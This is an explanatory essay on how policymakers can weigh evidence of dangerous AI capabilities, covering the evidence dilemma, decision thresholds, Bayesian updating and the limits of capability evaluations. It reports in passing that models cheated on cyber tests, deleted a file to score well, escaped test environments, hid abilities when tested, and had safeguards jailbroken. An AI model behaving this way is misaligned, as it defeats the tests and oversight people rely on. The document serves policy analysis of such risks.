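# Evidence of dangerous AI capabilities in policy decisions: whether it can be had in time and how far it persuades

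## The choice between acting early and waiting for evidence

General-purpose AI systems are programs, such as chatbots and coding assistants, that can do many kinds of task. Some of their abilities can be used for good or harm. A system that finds software flaws can help the owner repair them or a criminal exploit them, and one that explains laboratory methods may help a medical researcher or someone who wants to make a biological weapon. A capability is dangerous if it could cause severe harm when people misuse the system or lose control of it. Companies, government institutes and outside researchers look for dangerous capabilities with tests called capability evaluations.

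Governments seldom have the evidence they would like when they decide what to require of companies that build AI systems. The systems change within months, while evidence about their effects takes longer to collect and longer still to check. If officials act on the first worrying test, they may burden a useful technology with a rule that protects nobody, but if they wait for proof, it may come only in the form of actual harm. Researchers call this the evidence dilemma.

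### How the International AI Safety Reports state the dilemma

The term became widely used through a series of scientific reports that governments agreed to support at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the series. About 30 countries nominate members of its advisory panel. The writers do not recommend policies. In the first edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), 75 experts left policymakers to judge how cautious to be about risks that remain ambiguous.

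The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) warns that early measures based on limited evidence "might turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary", while waiting for stronger evidence "could leave society unprepared or even make mitigation impossible", for instance if capabilities leap ahead. The case against waiting depends largely on such leaps, because a government can respond to a slowly growing risk as it grows. The report's example of a fast-growing risk is academic cheating with AI, which went from negligible to widespread within a year. Preparation matters more the faster a risk arrives, but while the evidence is incomplete, nobody can be sure that the risk will arrive at all, or that it has not already arrived.

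The 2025 edition had this problem itself. Its writers stopped work on 5 December 2024, and before it came out in January, OpenAI shared early results for a new model, o3, which did markedly better than any earlier model on several of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and science. Bengio added a note warning readers that AI had gained capabilities since the text was written. Nine months later the team issued an update between editions, and Bengio, Clare and Prunkl conceded in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that a yearly report was too slow for the field.

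The second full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026), kept both sides of the dilemma but described the risks of acting too early more severely. It warns that early action "can lead to entrenching ineffective interventions" and that some interventions may do harm. The 2025 key findings had mentioned only measures that fail or turn out to be unnecessary. In 2025 Bengio traced the dilemma to the pace and unpredictability of AI progress and listed companies' private knowledge as a separate difficulty. The 2026 edition treats that private knowledge as a root cause of the dilemma, along with gaps in scientific understanding. Of these two causes, a government can address only the first by legal order, by requiring companies to disclose what they know.

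The dilemma remains even though there is more evidence. In the news site Transformer's interview *Yoshua Bengio*, published at the launch, Bengio pointed to early signs of deception and cheating in AI models as empirical support for worries that had been theoretical a year before. He also thought that the means of managing the risks were falling further behind. That summer, a United Nations scientific panel that he co-chairs described the dilemma in much the same terms. The panel wrote in a press release, quoted in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), that governments may get clear evidence only after their chance to use it has passed.

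How much weight each side deserves depends partly on what a government can undo later. Those who favour early action can point to open-weight models. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, anyone can download them and run the model. Users can also remove the safeguards that stop people from using some of its capabilities, and nobody can recall the copies. If a government gets evidence of danger only after the release, it can no longer keep the model from the public.

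One argument for waiting is that early rules quickly become outdated. Some existing rules base the duties that apply to a model on the computing power used to train it. Developers have since learned to improve performance by letting a model use more computing power for each answer, which a training threshold does not capture. Broad restrictions on hacking skills also hinder defenders, who need many of the same skills to find flaws before attackers do and patch them.

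Governments and companies have options between a ban and doing nothing. In 2025 the AI companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released models with extra protection against biological misuse. According to Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, the companies could neither prove that the models posed this risk nor rule it out. A filter on a chatbot costs much less than a cancelled release, so a company can reasonably add one on weaker evidence. Another option is evidence-seeking policy, meaning rules whose main aim is to produce and disclose evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) quotes the dilemma and goes on to recommend public transparency, access for outside researchers and the reporting of adverse events. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise asks policymakers to set up reporting by developers that generates evidence.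 There is still disagreement about how much proof a government should demand before it goes beyond such measures.

### Four claims in one warning

A warning that an AI system is dangerous usually bundles four claims together:

1. The system has the capability.
2. A person would use the capability for harm and could get past the safeguards, or the system would use it unprompted.
3. Severe harm would follow.
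4. A particular policy would reduce that harm.

Bengio and colleagues make a similar division when they discuss AI systems escaping human control. They write that to escape, a system would need sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a setting that gave it access and opportunity.

For biological weapons, the strength of the evidence differs widely across the four claims. The evidence for the first is fairly strong. In one study, o3 outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. The second depends on people's intentions, which testing a model can't measure, and on safeguards, which researchers have bypassed by claiming a legitimate purpose or by asking about lesser-known chemical weapons. The third is even harder to establish, because a would-be attacker still has to obtain equipment and regulated materials and carry out difficult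 procedures by hand, and experts disagree about how much of an obstacle this remains. On the fourth, a company's filters can hamper people who use its chatbot, but not people who run an open-weight model on their own computers.

Each claim in the chain adds doubt. If an official gives the first claim a probability of 80%, and gives the second and third 80% each assuming the earlier claims hold, the chance of severe harm by this route is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. Given the stakes, that may be ample reason to act, but it is much lower than the 80% given to each claim. The fourth claim is somewhat separate, because a proposed remedy can be useless even if the danger is real.

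People who seem to disagree about "the evidence" are often arguing about different claims. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reported that in October 2026 about 400 scientists, including Bengio, asked for an international body to set containment standards for AI systems with advanced hacking skills and to keep a registry of security incidents. Their letter followed cases in which AI models had escaped poorly sealed test environments and compromised outside systems. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, did not sign. He accepts that the incidents happened but has argued that they mainly reflect engineering failures and not an existential risk, so he disputes what they imply about future harm. Days before the letter, the European Union's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had made a claim about policy, that the EU's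 AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue systems. Another test of hacking skill would not settle either one's disagreement with the signatories.

### The kinds of evidence and the people who use them

Six kinds of evidence recur in these debates. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a marking scheme, which testers use to compare AI systems with each other or with human experts. An agent task gives a system tools and a goal to reach by itself, such as finding vulnerabilities in real software. In expert probing, or red-teaming, specialists act as attackers and adapt their attempts to the system they are testing, often looking for a way around its safeguards, called a jailbreak. An uplift study is an experiment that compares how well people do a risky task, or a harmless substitute for it, with and without AI help. A real incident is a case outside the laboratory, such as the cyberattacks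 of late 2025 in which hackers, allegedly sponsored by the Chinese state, used Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. An expert forecast is a specialist's estimate of how likely a future event is.

Benchmarks and agent tasks bear mostly on the first claim. Red-teaming also bears on the second, because it tests the safeguards. Uplift studies come closer to the third, since they measure what people manage to do, but their results on biological risk have been mixed. According to Bengio and colleagues, earlier studies, which had few and perhaps unrepresentative participants, found little or no effect, while a later one found that a model without its safeguards helped substantially on stand-in tasks. Incidents show that a harm is possible, though investigators often cannot tell how much the AI contributed. Evidence on the fourth claim must come largely from policies already tried. Bengio and colleagues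 judged it too early to assess in detail the effects of the recent EU, South Korean and Californian laws on AI risk management.

The people who are supposed to use this evidence have different jobs. Legislators write general duties, such as requiring companies to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Ministers propose laws and decide on spending, including the budgets of public testing bodies such as the British government's AI Security Institute. Regulators apply the law to particular companies. They may attach conditions to a release or, where a statute allows it, order a product off the market. Security officials handle secret information about hostile states and criminal groups, and advise on who should have access to the most capable systems. Governments also decide who may test which models. In October 2026, for example, the Trump administration lifted its block on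 American companies giving the British institute early access to their models. But companies make many of the first decisions, including when to test a model and whether to release it.

### How good evidence can fail to matter

Suppose 200 volunteers with no training in biology take part in an uplift study, attempting a harmless laboratory procedure that resembles one step in making a weapon. Half have only the internet, and 8 of those 100 succeed. The other half also have a new AI model, and 40 succeed. The researchers worked carefully and the result is correct. A minister in the country where the model's developer is based has to decide whether to set conditions on the model's release. The study could fail to affect her decision in at least four ways.

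The evidence may come too late. If the study takes seven months and the company publishes the model's weights in the third, the result describes a system that thousands of people have already downloaded. If the minister had also wanted a new law, she would have needed even longer. Bengio and colleagues contrast the month-to-month improvement of the best AI systems with the years that major legislation usually takes. Reassuring results can also go out of date, as those of several early studies of biological risk did, because a study that finds no uplift from last year's model is weak evidence about this year's.

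If a developer runs a study itself, finishes in time and keeps the results private, a minister may have to decide as though nobody had done the study. Developers know what problems came up during training and how their models did on internal tests, but they don't share much of this outside the company. Some of their reasons are legitimate. Disclosure can reveal commercial secrets or weaken a model's security, and in biology a detailed account of what worked might help an attacker or even break the law.

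A policymaker may also see a company's test results in time and not believe them. She may suspect the company of advertising how powerful its product is, or doubt that a model that succeeds at a harmless procedure could also help with a weapon. These doubts are reasonable, because tests before release often overstate how useful a system is in practice. They can also understate it, since some models behave differently when they detect signs of a test. She cannot simply defer to experts either, because they disagree. In the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, Bengio recorded that some experts thought risks such as AI-enabled biological attacks were decades away, while others with the same evidence expected society-wide harm within a few years.

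Finally, she may be convinced but have no power to act. If the law lets her request documents but not delay a release, she will send the same letter whether the figure is 40 in 100 or 10 in 100. Voluntary arrangements can leave a government in this position. Under the accord that six American companies signed at the White House in September 2026, outside assessors are to examine each company's safety practices. Their reports go to a committee of the company's own board, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83*.

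## When a test result should change a decision

A minister who receives a test result in time, believes it, and has the power to act on it still has to decide whether it is strong enough to justify acting. Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, offers a rule. It depends on how likely she thought the danger was before the test, how well the test separates dangerous systems from harmless ones, and how the downsides of acting compare with the harm that acting would prevent.

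### The action threshold

Let C be the cost of acting, L the loss that acting would prevent if the danger is real, and p the probability that it is real. The expected loss prevented is p × L, so acting is worthwhile when p × L is greater than C. This is equivalent to p being greater than C/L, which is the action threshold.

Suppose a government is considering conditions on the release of an AI model. The conditions would do society 1 unit of harm through delays and compliance work, but would prevent 20 units of harm if the model is dangerous. The threshold probability of danger is then 1/20, or 5%. An official who sees a 6% chance that the model is dangerous should impose the conditions, even though she thinks they will probably prove unnecessary.

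L includes only the harm the conditions would prevent. If they would prevent only half the harm, L falls to 10 and the threshold rises to 10%. An official who doubts that a policy works therefore needs more evidence to adopt it, just as they would if it cost more.

The same rule can guide a decision about whether to release a model. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares the harm from releasing an unsafe model with the harm from delaying a safe one. If the first is 100 times the second, release makes sense only while the odds of danger are no higher than 1 to 100. In the example above the ratio is 19, because a needless intervention wastes 1 unit, while a missed danger loses 20 units but saves the 1 unit that intervening would have used. The threshold is therefore odds of 1 to 19, or a probability of 5%.

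### How far a result moves the probability

Suppose a test comes out positive for 80% of dangerous systems and 20% of harmless ones. A positive result is then four times as likely if the system is dangerous as if it is harmless, so its likelihood ratio is 4. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, an official multiplies her earlier odds that the system is dangerous by this ratio to get her new odds.

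An official who starts at 2% has odds of 2 to 98. A positive result raises the odds to 8 to 98, a probability of about 7.5%, so she crosses the 5% threshold and acts. Her colleague starts at 0.2%, or 2 to 998. The same result raises his odds to 8 to 998, about 0.8%, and he does not act. To reach 5%, he would need a result with a likelihood ratio of about 26. Both have fully accounted for the evidence, and they disagree about what to do only because they started with different probabilities.

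A negative result has a ratio of 20/80, or one quarter, and would lower the estimate of the official who started at 2% to about 0.5%. A clean result is stronger evidence of safety the more often an unsafe system would fail the test. Kaur calculates how many test prompts a model must answer without a single harmful response to justify release, assuming that a mistaken release is 100 times as bad as a needless delay and that the model is initially as likely to be unsafe as acceptable. If an unsafe system would give a harmful answer once in 100 prompts, and an acceptable one half as often, 915 prompts are enough. If the unsafe rate is once in 10,000, the model needs 92,097.

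A high score alone is not strong evidence of danger. If harmless systems pass a test almost as often as dangerous ones, the ratio of the two pass rates is close to 1, and a pass should barely change anyone's estimate of the danger. This happens to a benchmark once nearly every new model scores near the top. It can also happen with a test that detects a capability perfectly, if most systems with that capability would never contribute to serious harm. Kaur makes the same point about attempts to get past a model's safeguards. If a method draws harmful answers from 90% of unsafe models but also from 85% of safe ones, five failed attempts with it are weaker evidence of safety than one failed attempt with a method that works on 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. A company that publishes only the 90% figure omits the rate for safe models, which matters as much.

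Several tests can add up to strong evidence if they are independent. Two independent positives multiply the odds by 16 and three by 64, which would raise the official's estimate from 0.2% to about 11%. But suppose the second test reproduces the first one's verdict half the time, perhaps because the two share many questions. After a first positive, the second would be positive for 90% of dangerous systems and 60% of harmless ones. It would multiply the odds by only 1.5, so the two positives together would multiply them by 6 instead of 16. The same problem arises within a single benchmark if its writers produced many questions from a few templates. By Kaur's calculation, if each template yields 25 questions with even a modest correlation of 0.1 between the answers, a benchmark of 520 questions provides only as much information as about 150 independent ones.

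### Why expected results change little

Before the test, the official who starts at 2% can work out how each result would change her estimate. She has a 21.2% chance of seeing a positive result (80% of 2%, plus 20% of 98%), which would raise her estimate to about 7.5%, and a 78.8% chance of seeing a negative one, which would lower it to about 0.5%. The average of these two estimates, weighted by their chances, is 2%, the same as her starting estimate.

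Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI risk, described a rule that applies to every test in his essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. The probability a person expects to hold, on average, after seeing the evidence must equal the probability she holds now. If she expects a test to leave her more worried on average, she should already be more worried.

A result everyone expected should therefore have little effect. Suppose the official is 95% sure that a new model will pass a hacking test. A pass can raise her 2% estimate to at most 2.1% (2% divided by 0.95), because the estimate already allows for a pass. A surprising failure could lower it almost to zero. An official who doesn't react to an alarming headline may be closed to evidence, or she may have expected the result.

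The rule also helps expose a common error. Yudkowsky's essay cites Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of people accused of witchcraft. Spee described how accusers took a woman's flight as proof of guilt, but if she stayed, they concluded that the devil had held her back. Treating a positive AI test as proof of danger and a negative one as proof that the model hid its abilities is the same mistake. Models may well hide abilities, but that possibility makes both results weaker evidence. If half of the dangerous systems that would have tested positive hid their abilities, the test would be positive for only 40% of dangerous systems. A positive result would then double the odds of danger instead of quadrupling them, and a negative result would reduce them by only a quarter.

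A single test result may do little to settle disagreement about AI risk. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, mostly forecasters with strong records. They spent eight weeks looking for questions, answerable by 2030, that would most change their minds. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the sceptics ended with a median probability of 0.12% that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the worried group with 20%. One of the strongest questions was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that an AI system had dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to copy itself and avoid shutdown. The researchers expected one of the top questions to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups. They pointed out that if a single question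 could do much more, the two sides would already disagree less. Several findings together might have a larger effect, but the study did not measure how closely the questions were related.

### What a test is worth and what delay takes away

Without a test, the official who sees a 2% chance of danger does not act, so her expected loss is 2% of 20, or 0.40. With a free test that gives an immediate result, she acts if the result is positive. The chance of a positive result is 21.2% and acting carries a loss of 1, so the expected loss from acting is 0.212. The test also misses a fifth of dangerous systems, which leaves a 0.4% chance (a fifth of 2%) of losing 20, or an expected loss of 0.08. Her total expected loss with the test is 0.292. The test therefore reduces her expected loss by 0.108, which is called the value of information.

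The philosopher Brian Skyrms sets out the general form of this comparison. Someone who decides now picks the act with the highest expected value, while someone who waits for an experiment can pick the best act for each possible result. The value of waiting is the average value of those best acts over the possible results. If the experiment is free and immediate, waiting for it can never be worse, since she could ignore the result. It is better only if at least one result would change what she does.

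| Probability before the test | After a positive | After a negative | When the official acts | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.05% | Never | 0 |
| 2% | 7.5% | 0.5% | After a positive | 0.108 |
| 10% | 31% | 2.7% | After a positive | 0.34 |
| 30% | 63% | 9.7% | Whatever the result | 0 |

With these costs, the test is useful only to officials whose initial probability is between about 1.3% and 17%. Officials with a lower or higher initial probability can reasonably decide without waiting for it. Tests also take money and staff time. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) argues that when two evaluations are about equally informative, only the less burdensome one is necessary.

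Most results take time, however, and some of the harm may happen first. Let d be the fraction of the avoidable loss that occurs by then. The 2% official has a 1.6% chance of facing a dangerous system that tests positive, in which case she loses 20 × d to the delay. Her expected loss from the delay is therefore 0.32d, which reduces the test's value from 0.108 to 0.108 − 0.32d. If a quarter of the harm comes first, the test is worth 0.028. Its value reaches zero when d is about a third, because too little preventable harm then remains for even a positive result to justify acting.

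Delay is more dangerous for an official who already has good reason to act. At a 10% probability of danger, her expected loss is 1 if she acts at once and 0.66 if she tests first and gets the result immediately. Delay adds 1.6d to the second figure, where d is the share of the harm that would come before the result. If d is more than about 21%, she does better to act without testing.

The size of d depends on the kind of harm. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that when a risk spreads exponentially, waiting for complete information can cost orders of magnitude more than early action, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis can favour precaution. But learning later also has advantages. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares a pause for safety research now with an equally long pause later. Stronger models may make the later research more productive,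 and its findings will be fresher when they are needed, whereas findings about today's models lose some of their value as the models change. Until the later pause, however, development continues without the protection of that research, and a fair comparison has to count the hazard people face during that time.

### Measures that can be undone

An official can temporarily hold the release, a step between imposing the full conditions and doing nothing. Suppose a quarter of the harm, 5 units, would come before the test result, and a hold would prevent it but have a downside of 0.05 units. The hold is then worthwhile if the probability of harm is above 0.05/5, or 1%. The official who puts that probability at 2% should impose the hold, but not yet the full conditions, and decide what to do next when the result comes in. Her colleague, who puts it at 0.2%, should not impose either.

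Such a measure is appealing partly because the official can change her mind. Economists use the term "option value" for the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. It is often an argument for waiting, but it can also be an argument for acting early. In *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, Robert Pindyck (1998) distinguishes two kinds of irreversibility. Spending that society cannot get back, such as on new equipment for power stations, is a reason to wait for better information, while permanent damage is a reason to act sooner. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher had already made the argument for protecting the environment early. *Metis AI* (2026) gives their term, "quasi-option value", for the value of being able to respond to later information.

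In Pindyck's own models, greater uncertainty always leads to more delay. In one example, where pollution never clears naturally, the government should cut emissions at once if the pollution level is predictable. With moderate random variation, it should wait until the stock reaches 6.74 million tons, and with strong variation, 16.21 million. Delay is better in these cases because adopting the policy commits society to all of its future costs, while waiting a little longer adds only a little pollution. Pindyck admits that treating every policy cost as unrecoverable "may be extreme". His result applies poorly to open-weight models, because a government can lift a temporary hold on a release but cannot undo the release, and much of the damage may follow from that one event.

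Waiting also keeps an option open only if the government will be able to use it. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of how firms adopt AI, argues that delaying an investment counts as an option only if the firm has a credible right to act later and a real decision to make then. Similarly, a ministry with no legal power over releases and no staff who can read a test report gains little by waiting for test results.

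### Radical Optionality

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI build a strategy for governing AI around this problem. They want governments to avoid strict rules for now while quickly building the ability to regulate well if it becomes necessary. They start from four assumptions. AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did could arrive within ten years. Nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to manage it. Some government oversight is inevitable because the technology will have military as well as civilian uses. The institutions to provide that oversight will take years to build, so governments cannot wait until the technology exists.

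Most of Winter and Bullock's proposals are evidence-seeking policies. Companies would report sensitive details to a government office and publish the rest, and independent auditors would check what they do. Employees who warned the government about a serious danger would have legal protection. Governments would also fund more testing, hire more technical experts and help companies guard their models against theft. Winter and Bullock think governments should spend almost without limit on such measures, since even a 5% chance of improving a transition this large would justify the money. They worry instead about slowing innovation, but think these measures would have a negligible effect on it. They estimate that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send one email every few months.

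The worked example supports part of this argument. The official who puts the chance of danger at 0.2% has no use for the test described above. But if a more accurate test were positive for 80% of dangerous systems and only 1% of harmless ones, a positive result would raise his estimate to about 14%. If that test were free and immediate, it would reduce his expected loss from 0.04 to about 0.02. So even a sceptic who rejects the release conditions should be willing to pay for a much better test, but only up to 2% of what the conditions would cost.

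In his newsletter Import AI (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with all the recommendations. Others may fear that a regulator with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock take this concern seriously and rely on elected politicians to keep agencies in check. They also chose not to propose wider emergency powers, because a government could abuse them.

It is harder to decide when to stop preparing and act. In a shorter version of the argument in the magazine AI Frontiers, Bullock (2026) says he can't promise that everyone will agree on when AI has become advanced enough to make regulation a matter of national security. The essay recommends rules that take effect when a stated condition is met, but it does not say what the condition should be. Better information also does not by itself prevent harm that occurs while officials are still collecting it.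 People who expect the danger to arrive quickly therefore have reason to want more than optionality, though Bullock argues they should still prefer optionality to the status quo.

### Objections to the rule

An official can often use this arithmetic without knowing the exact probabilities, because she needs to know only whether the risk is above the threshold for acting. If she thinks a starting figure anywhere from 2% to 4% is reasonable, a positive result raises it to between 7.5% and 14%, and she should act anywhere in that range. If her starting range is 0.2% to 2%, the result does not settle the decision, but she can still calculate how strong the next piece of evidence would have to be. She can also break the question into parts that are easier to estimate. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes doing this with Bayesian networks, diagrams that link the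 steps leading to a harm and combine the evidence about each. The method needs good data on past incidents, which is one reason the paper begins with cyberattacks, where such data are more plentiful.

Another reply is to look for a policy that works tolerably well even in the worst case. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a company that knows at least as much about a technology as its regulator and gives too little weight to the harm the technology could do to others. The company and the regulator both learn about the danger as the technology spreads and as time passes. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that a cap on how far the company can scale up, revised as new information arrives, gives the regulator the best guaranteed outcome across all the ways the company might learn and all the preferences the model allows. The regulator therefore does not need to guess what the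 company knows or wants, but setting the cap still requires an initial probability that the technology is harmful, so the result answers only part of the objection.

People also disagree about C and L. A company may count the lost sales, a patient the delayed medicine, and a security official the attack that a rule might prevent. If C doubles to 2, the threshold rises to 10%, and a single positive no longer persuades the official who started at 2%. Her colleague, whose estimate after a positive is 0.8%, would act only if the loss were at least about 126 times the cost. If two officials agree on the probability but still disagree about what to do, more testing cannot resolve their dispute, and they need to argue about costs, harms and who should bear them.

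Some scholars argue that for a catastrophe such as human extinction, L is in effect infinite. The threshold then falls to zero, and any chance of danger justifies acting. Winter and Bullock accept this reasoning but doubt that it gives much guidance on AI, because advanced AI might also prevent a catastrophe, such as a pandemic or a nuclear war, and because authoritarian states would probably keep developing it whatever democracies did. They reject the strictest form of the precautionary principle, which would forbid a technology until its developer proved it safe, because that form ignores the harm regulation can do. The European Union's version is much closer to the rule in this section, since it weighs the drawbacks of regulating against those of not regulating.

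Finally, rules are hard to repeal. The economist Charles Sims treats political inflexibility as a form of irreversibility that favours weaker environmental policy. Irreversible damage has the opposite effect, but he notes that political inflexibility and unrecoverable costs together often outweigh it. Technological change can also make a rule outdated while it is still in force. Winter and Bullock give the example of SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it in 2024. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on an earlier one whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million.

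An official can allow for this by including the expected harm from an outdated rule in C. If that raises C from 1 to 2, the 2% official should wait for a second, independent positive result, which would raise her estimate to about 25%. She could instead keep C low by giving the rule an expiry date or letting an agency update its definitions. But a decision not to regulate can be just as hard to reverse. In 2025 a bill in the US Congress included a ten-year ban on states enforcing most of their AI laws, which the Senate removed by 99 votes to 1. Winter and Bullock point out that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, so the ban would probably have stayed in force even if later tests had shown that state laws were needed.

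## What tests of dangerous capabilities can show

Applying Bayes' rule to a test result requires knowing how often dangerous systems and harmless systems would pass the test. Nobody can measure these rates directly, because nobody has a collection of AI systems already known to be dangerous or harmless. Testers have to infer what people could do with a system in the world from what it did in a test. That inference has several steps, and a mistake at any of them can make an accurate score misleading.

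### From a score to a claim about danger

Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, start with the decision a test is meant to inform. In their example, an official must decide whether to allow the release of an AI system, and she worries that it could enable software developers with no security training to attack the critical infrastructure where they work. Her worry is a threat model, a description of who might do harm and how. The developers can already program and know the site, so there is little point in testing whether the system can teach them those things. They don't know how to move from one computer to others on the same network, so the test should measure the system's ability to do that. The official also sets a threshold in advance, and will treat the system as dangerous if its code crosses the network and does damage in 10% of attempts.

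All of this holds only if the official has correctly guessed where the danger lies. If the threat is an outsider, or a kind of attack nobody has thought of, the test measures the wrong thing.

Testers can't let a model attack a real power station, so they give it a substitute task and assume that a model that can do one can do the other. Some substitutes are poor. Researchers have measured hacking ability with puzzles from a public competition, one of which mainly required finding a way through a maze. Testers often cut off internet access for safety, although real attackers have it. If testers leave it on, a model may look up the published account of a software flaw, and the test no longer measures whether it can find new flaws.

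The result also depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's best performance. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example. In one test, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of memory flaws. Other researchers then gave the same model better tools, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

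The score itself can be wrong. Gekker and colleagues describe a model that gave the right answer to a hacking challenge without opening the file that contained it, evidently because the challenge had been in its training data. Another model, told to fix a program so that its output matched a certain file, deleted the file, produced no output and got nearly full marks. In 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that five leading models took shortcuts or broke the rules in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs on its cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Such behaviour can make a model look more able than it is. Pass-or-fail marking can make a model look less able, because one that gets 90% of a procedure right and slips at the end scores zero, even though a skilled person might have needed its help with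 only one part.

An official also needs a comparison with people to judge what a score means. A model may explain a dangerous procedure and still add little to the risk if people can find an equally good explanation with a search engine. The comparison must also be fair. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), AISI rates the difficulty of its tasks by how long an expert would need. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates, which could be too high or too low, for the rest.

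Testers often switch off a model's safeguards so that refusals do not hide what it can do. The score then applies to someone who has got past the safeguards. By December 2025, AISI had found a way past the safeguards of every system it had tested. However, Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reported that the time AISI's experts needed to find a jailbreak that worked across many requests had risen from minutes to several hours. The extra time gives some protection against an impatient amateur but much less against a determined group.

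Even someone with a capable model and no safeguards to overcome faces practical obstacles, in hacking as well as in biology. Many companies have security staff who watch for intruders and can disconnect machines. Testers can build some of these obstacles into a test, but this takes time and money, and they can only estimate the effect of the rest.

### Why passing and failing mean different things

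Most tests are easier than causing the harm they stand for, so a model's failure is more informative than its success. Luca Righetti explained why in *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* (2024), using the example of a chief executive who wants to know whether a new model could teach a beginner to make a biological weapon.

The model scores in the top 1% on Biology Olympiad questions, but critics say it may only be repeating what anyone could look up. Experts therefore write questions that a search engine can't answer. By 2024 the best models answered such questions about as well as PhD students who had an hour for each and could use the internet. But laboratory work takes more than facts, so the next test is whether a model can tell why an experiment went wrong. When the research organisation FutureHouse ran such a test, models did far worse than PhD-level researchers. Righetti's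 executive can now release the model with some confidence. But if next year's model passes, she still won't know whether a beginner would ask it the right questions or have the manual skill to follow its answers.

This kind of help requires troubleshooting, so a model that can't do it is probably safe in this respect. But a model that can may still be of little use to a beginner. When a model passes a test, companies make the next one harder. Righetti feared that by 2025 or 2026 models would match experts on every available test, but many decision-makers would still find the evidence too weak to justify costly measures. This nearly happened in biology in 2025, when o3 beat most experts at virology troubleshooting but developers still could not determine whether their models were dangerous.

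Righetti proposes starting from a test that would convince almost everyone and working backwards to one that researchers can afford. In his ideal experiment, non-experts try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish, half of them with AI and half with only the internet. Each gets $50,000, about three months and the kind of laboratory someone might set up in a garage. They have to find the method and buy the equipment themselves. He wants experts and officials to agree beforehand what result would justify action, but he admits that it is hard to decide whether a 5% success rate would be enough or whether it would take 50%.

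One reader of the essay argued that lack of laboratory skill offers little protection, since many people have worked in a laboratory for a month and could teach others the basics. Another asked what to conclude if both groups did well. The first reader answered that this would be bad news about biological weapons but would also mean that AI made little difference, so safeguards on models would not be the way to reduce the risk.

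### When a failed test does not reassure

The reassuring half of Righetti's argument holds only if the model lacks the ability. Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that tests cannot establish that it does. A success proves that a system can do at least that much, but a failure does not establish the limit of what it can do, because the system may succeed with better instructions, new tools or a little more training.

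AISI's tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview show that a failed test result can quickly go out of date. In April 2026 the model could not complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on a network that includes industrial equipment. AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. By May, AISI had a newer version of the same model, which completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. An official relying on the April result would have been wrong about a month later, even though no model with a new name had come out.

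A test with few attempts can also miss a capability. A model that succeeds in 10% of attempts has about a 35% chance of failing ten times in a row. Attackers can afford to keep trying. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) puts the cost of one long run with the Claude model Opus 4.6 at roughly $85.

A model may also hide an ability when it recognises a test. Extra training can sometimes reveal the ability, but Barnett and Thiergart point out that trainers need examples of the ability to train on. Trainers have no examples of a kind of attack that no human has discovered.

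How much these limits matter depends on the danger. To assess the risk of misuse, testers need only be better than the likely attackers at getting results from the model. Barnett and Thiergart think this is possible in principle, especially if the testers have versions of the model that attackers can't get. Once a company publishes a model's weights, or someone steals them, that advantage largely disappears. A system that acts on its own against its developers' wishes is harder to assess, because it might make better use of its abilities than the testers could. Its behaviour in a test also gives no firm evidence of what it would do in an unfamiliar situation.

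Barnett and Thiergart are equally doubtful about using tests to forecast dangerous abilities. Several AI companies' safety plans rely on a model showing a milder ability, as a warning, long enough before a dangerous one for the company to respond. But the two abilities could appear together, or so close together that both emerge between one round of testing and the next.

These arguments rule out proof of safety, but officials can often act on less than proof. If skilled testers with good tools and a large budget fail to get dangerous help from a model, an amateur is less likely to succeed this month. That is useful evidence for a decision about this month's release, but much weaker evidence about open weights, which people will still be using with better tools in two years.

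### A biology trial that moved neither side

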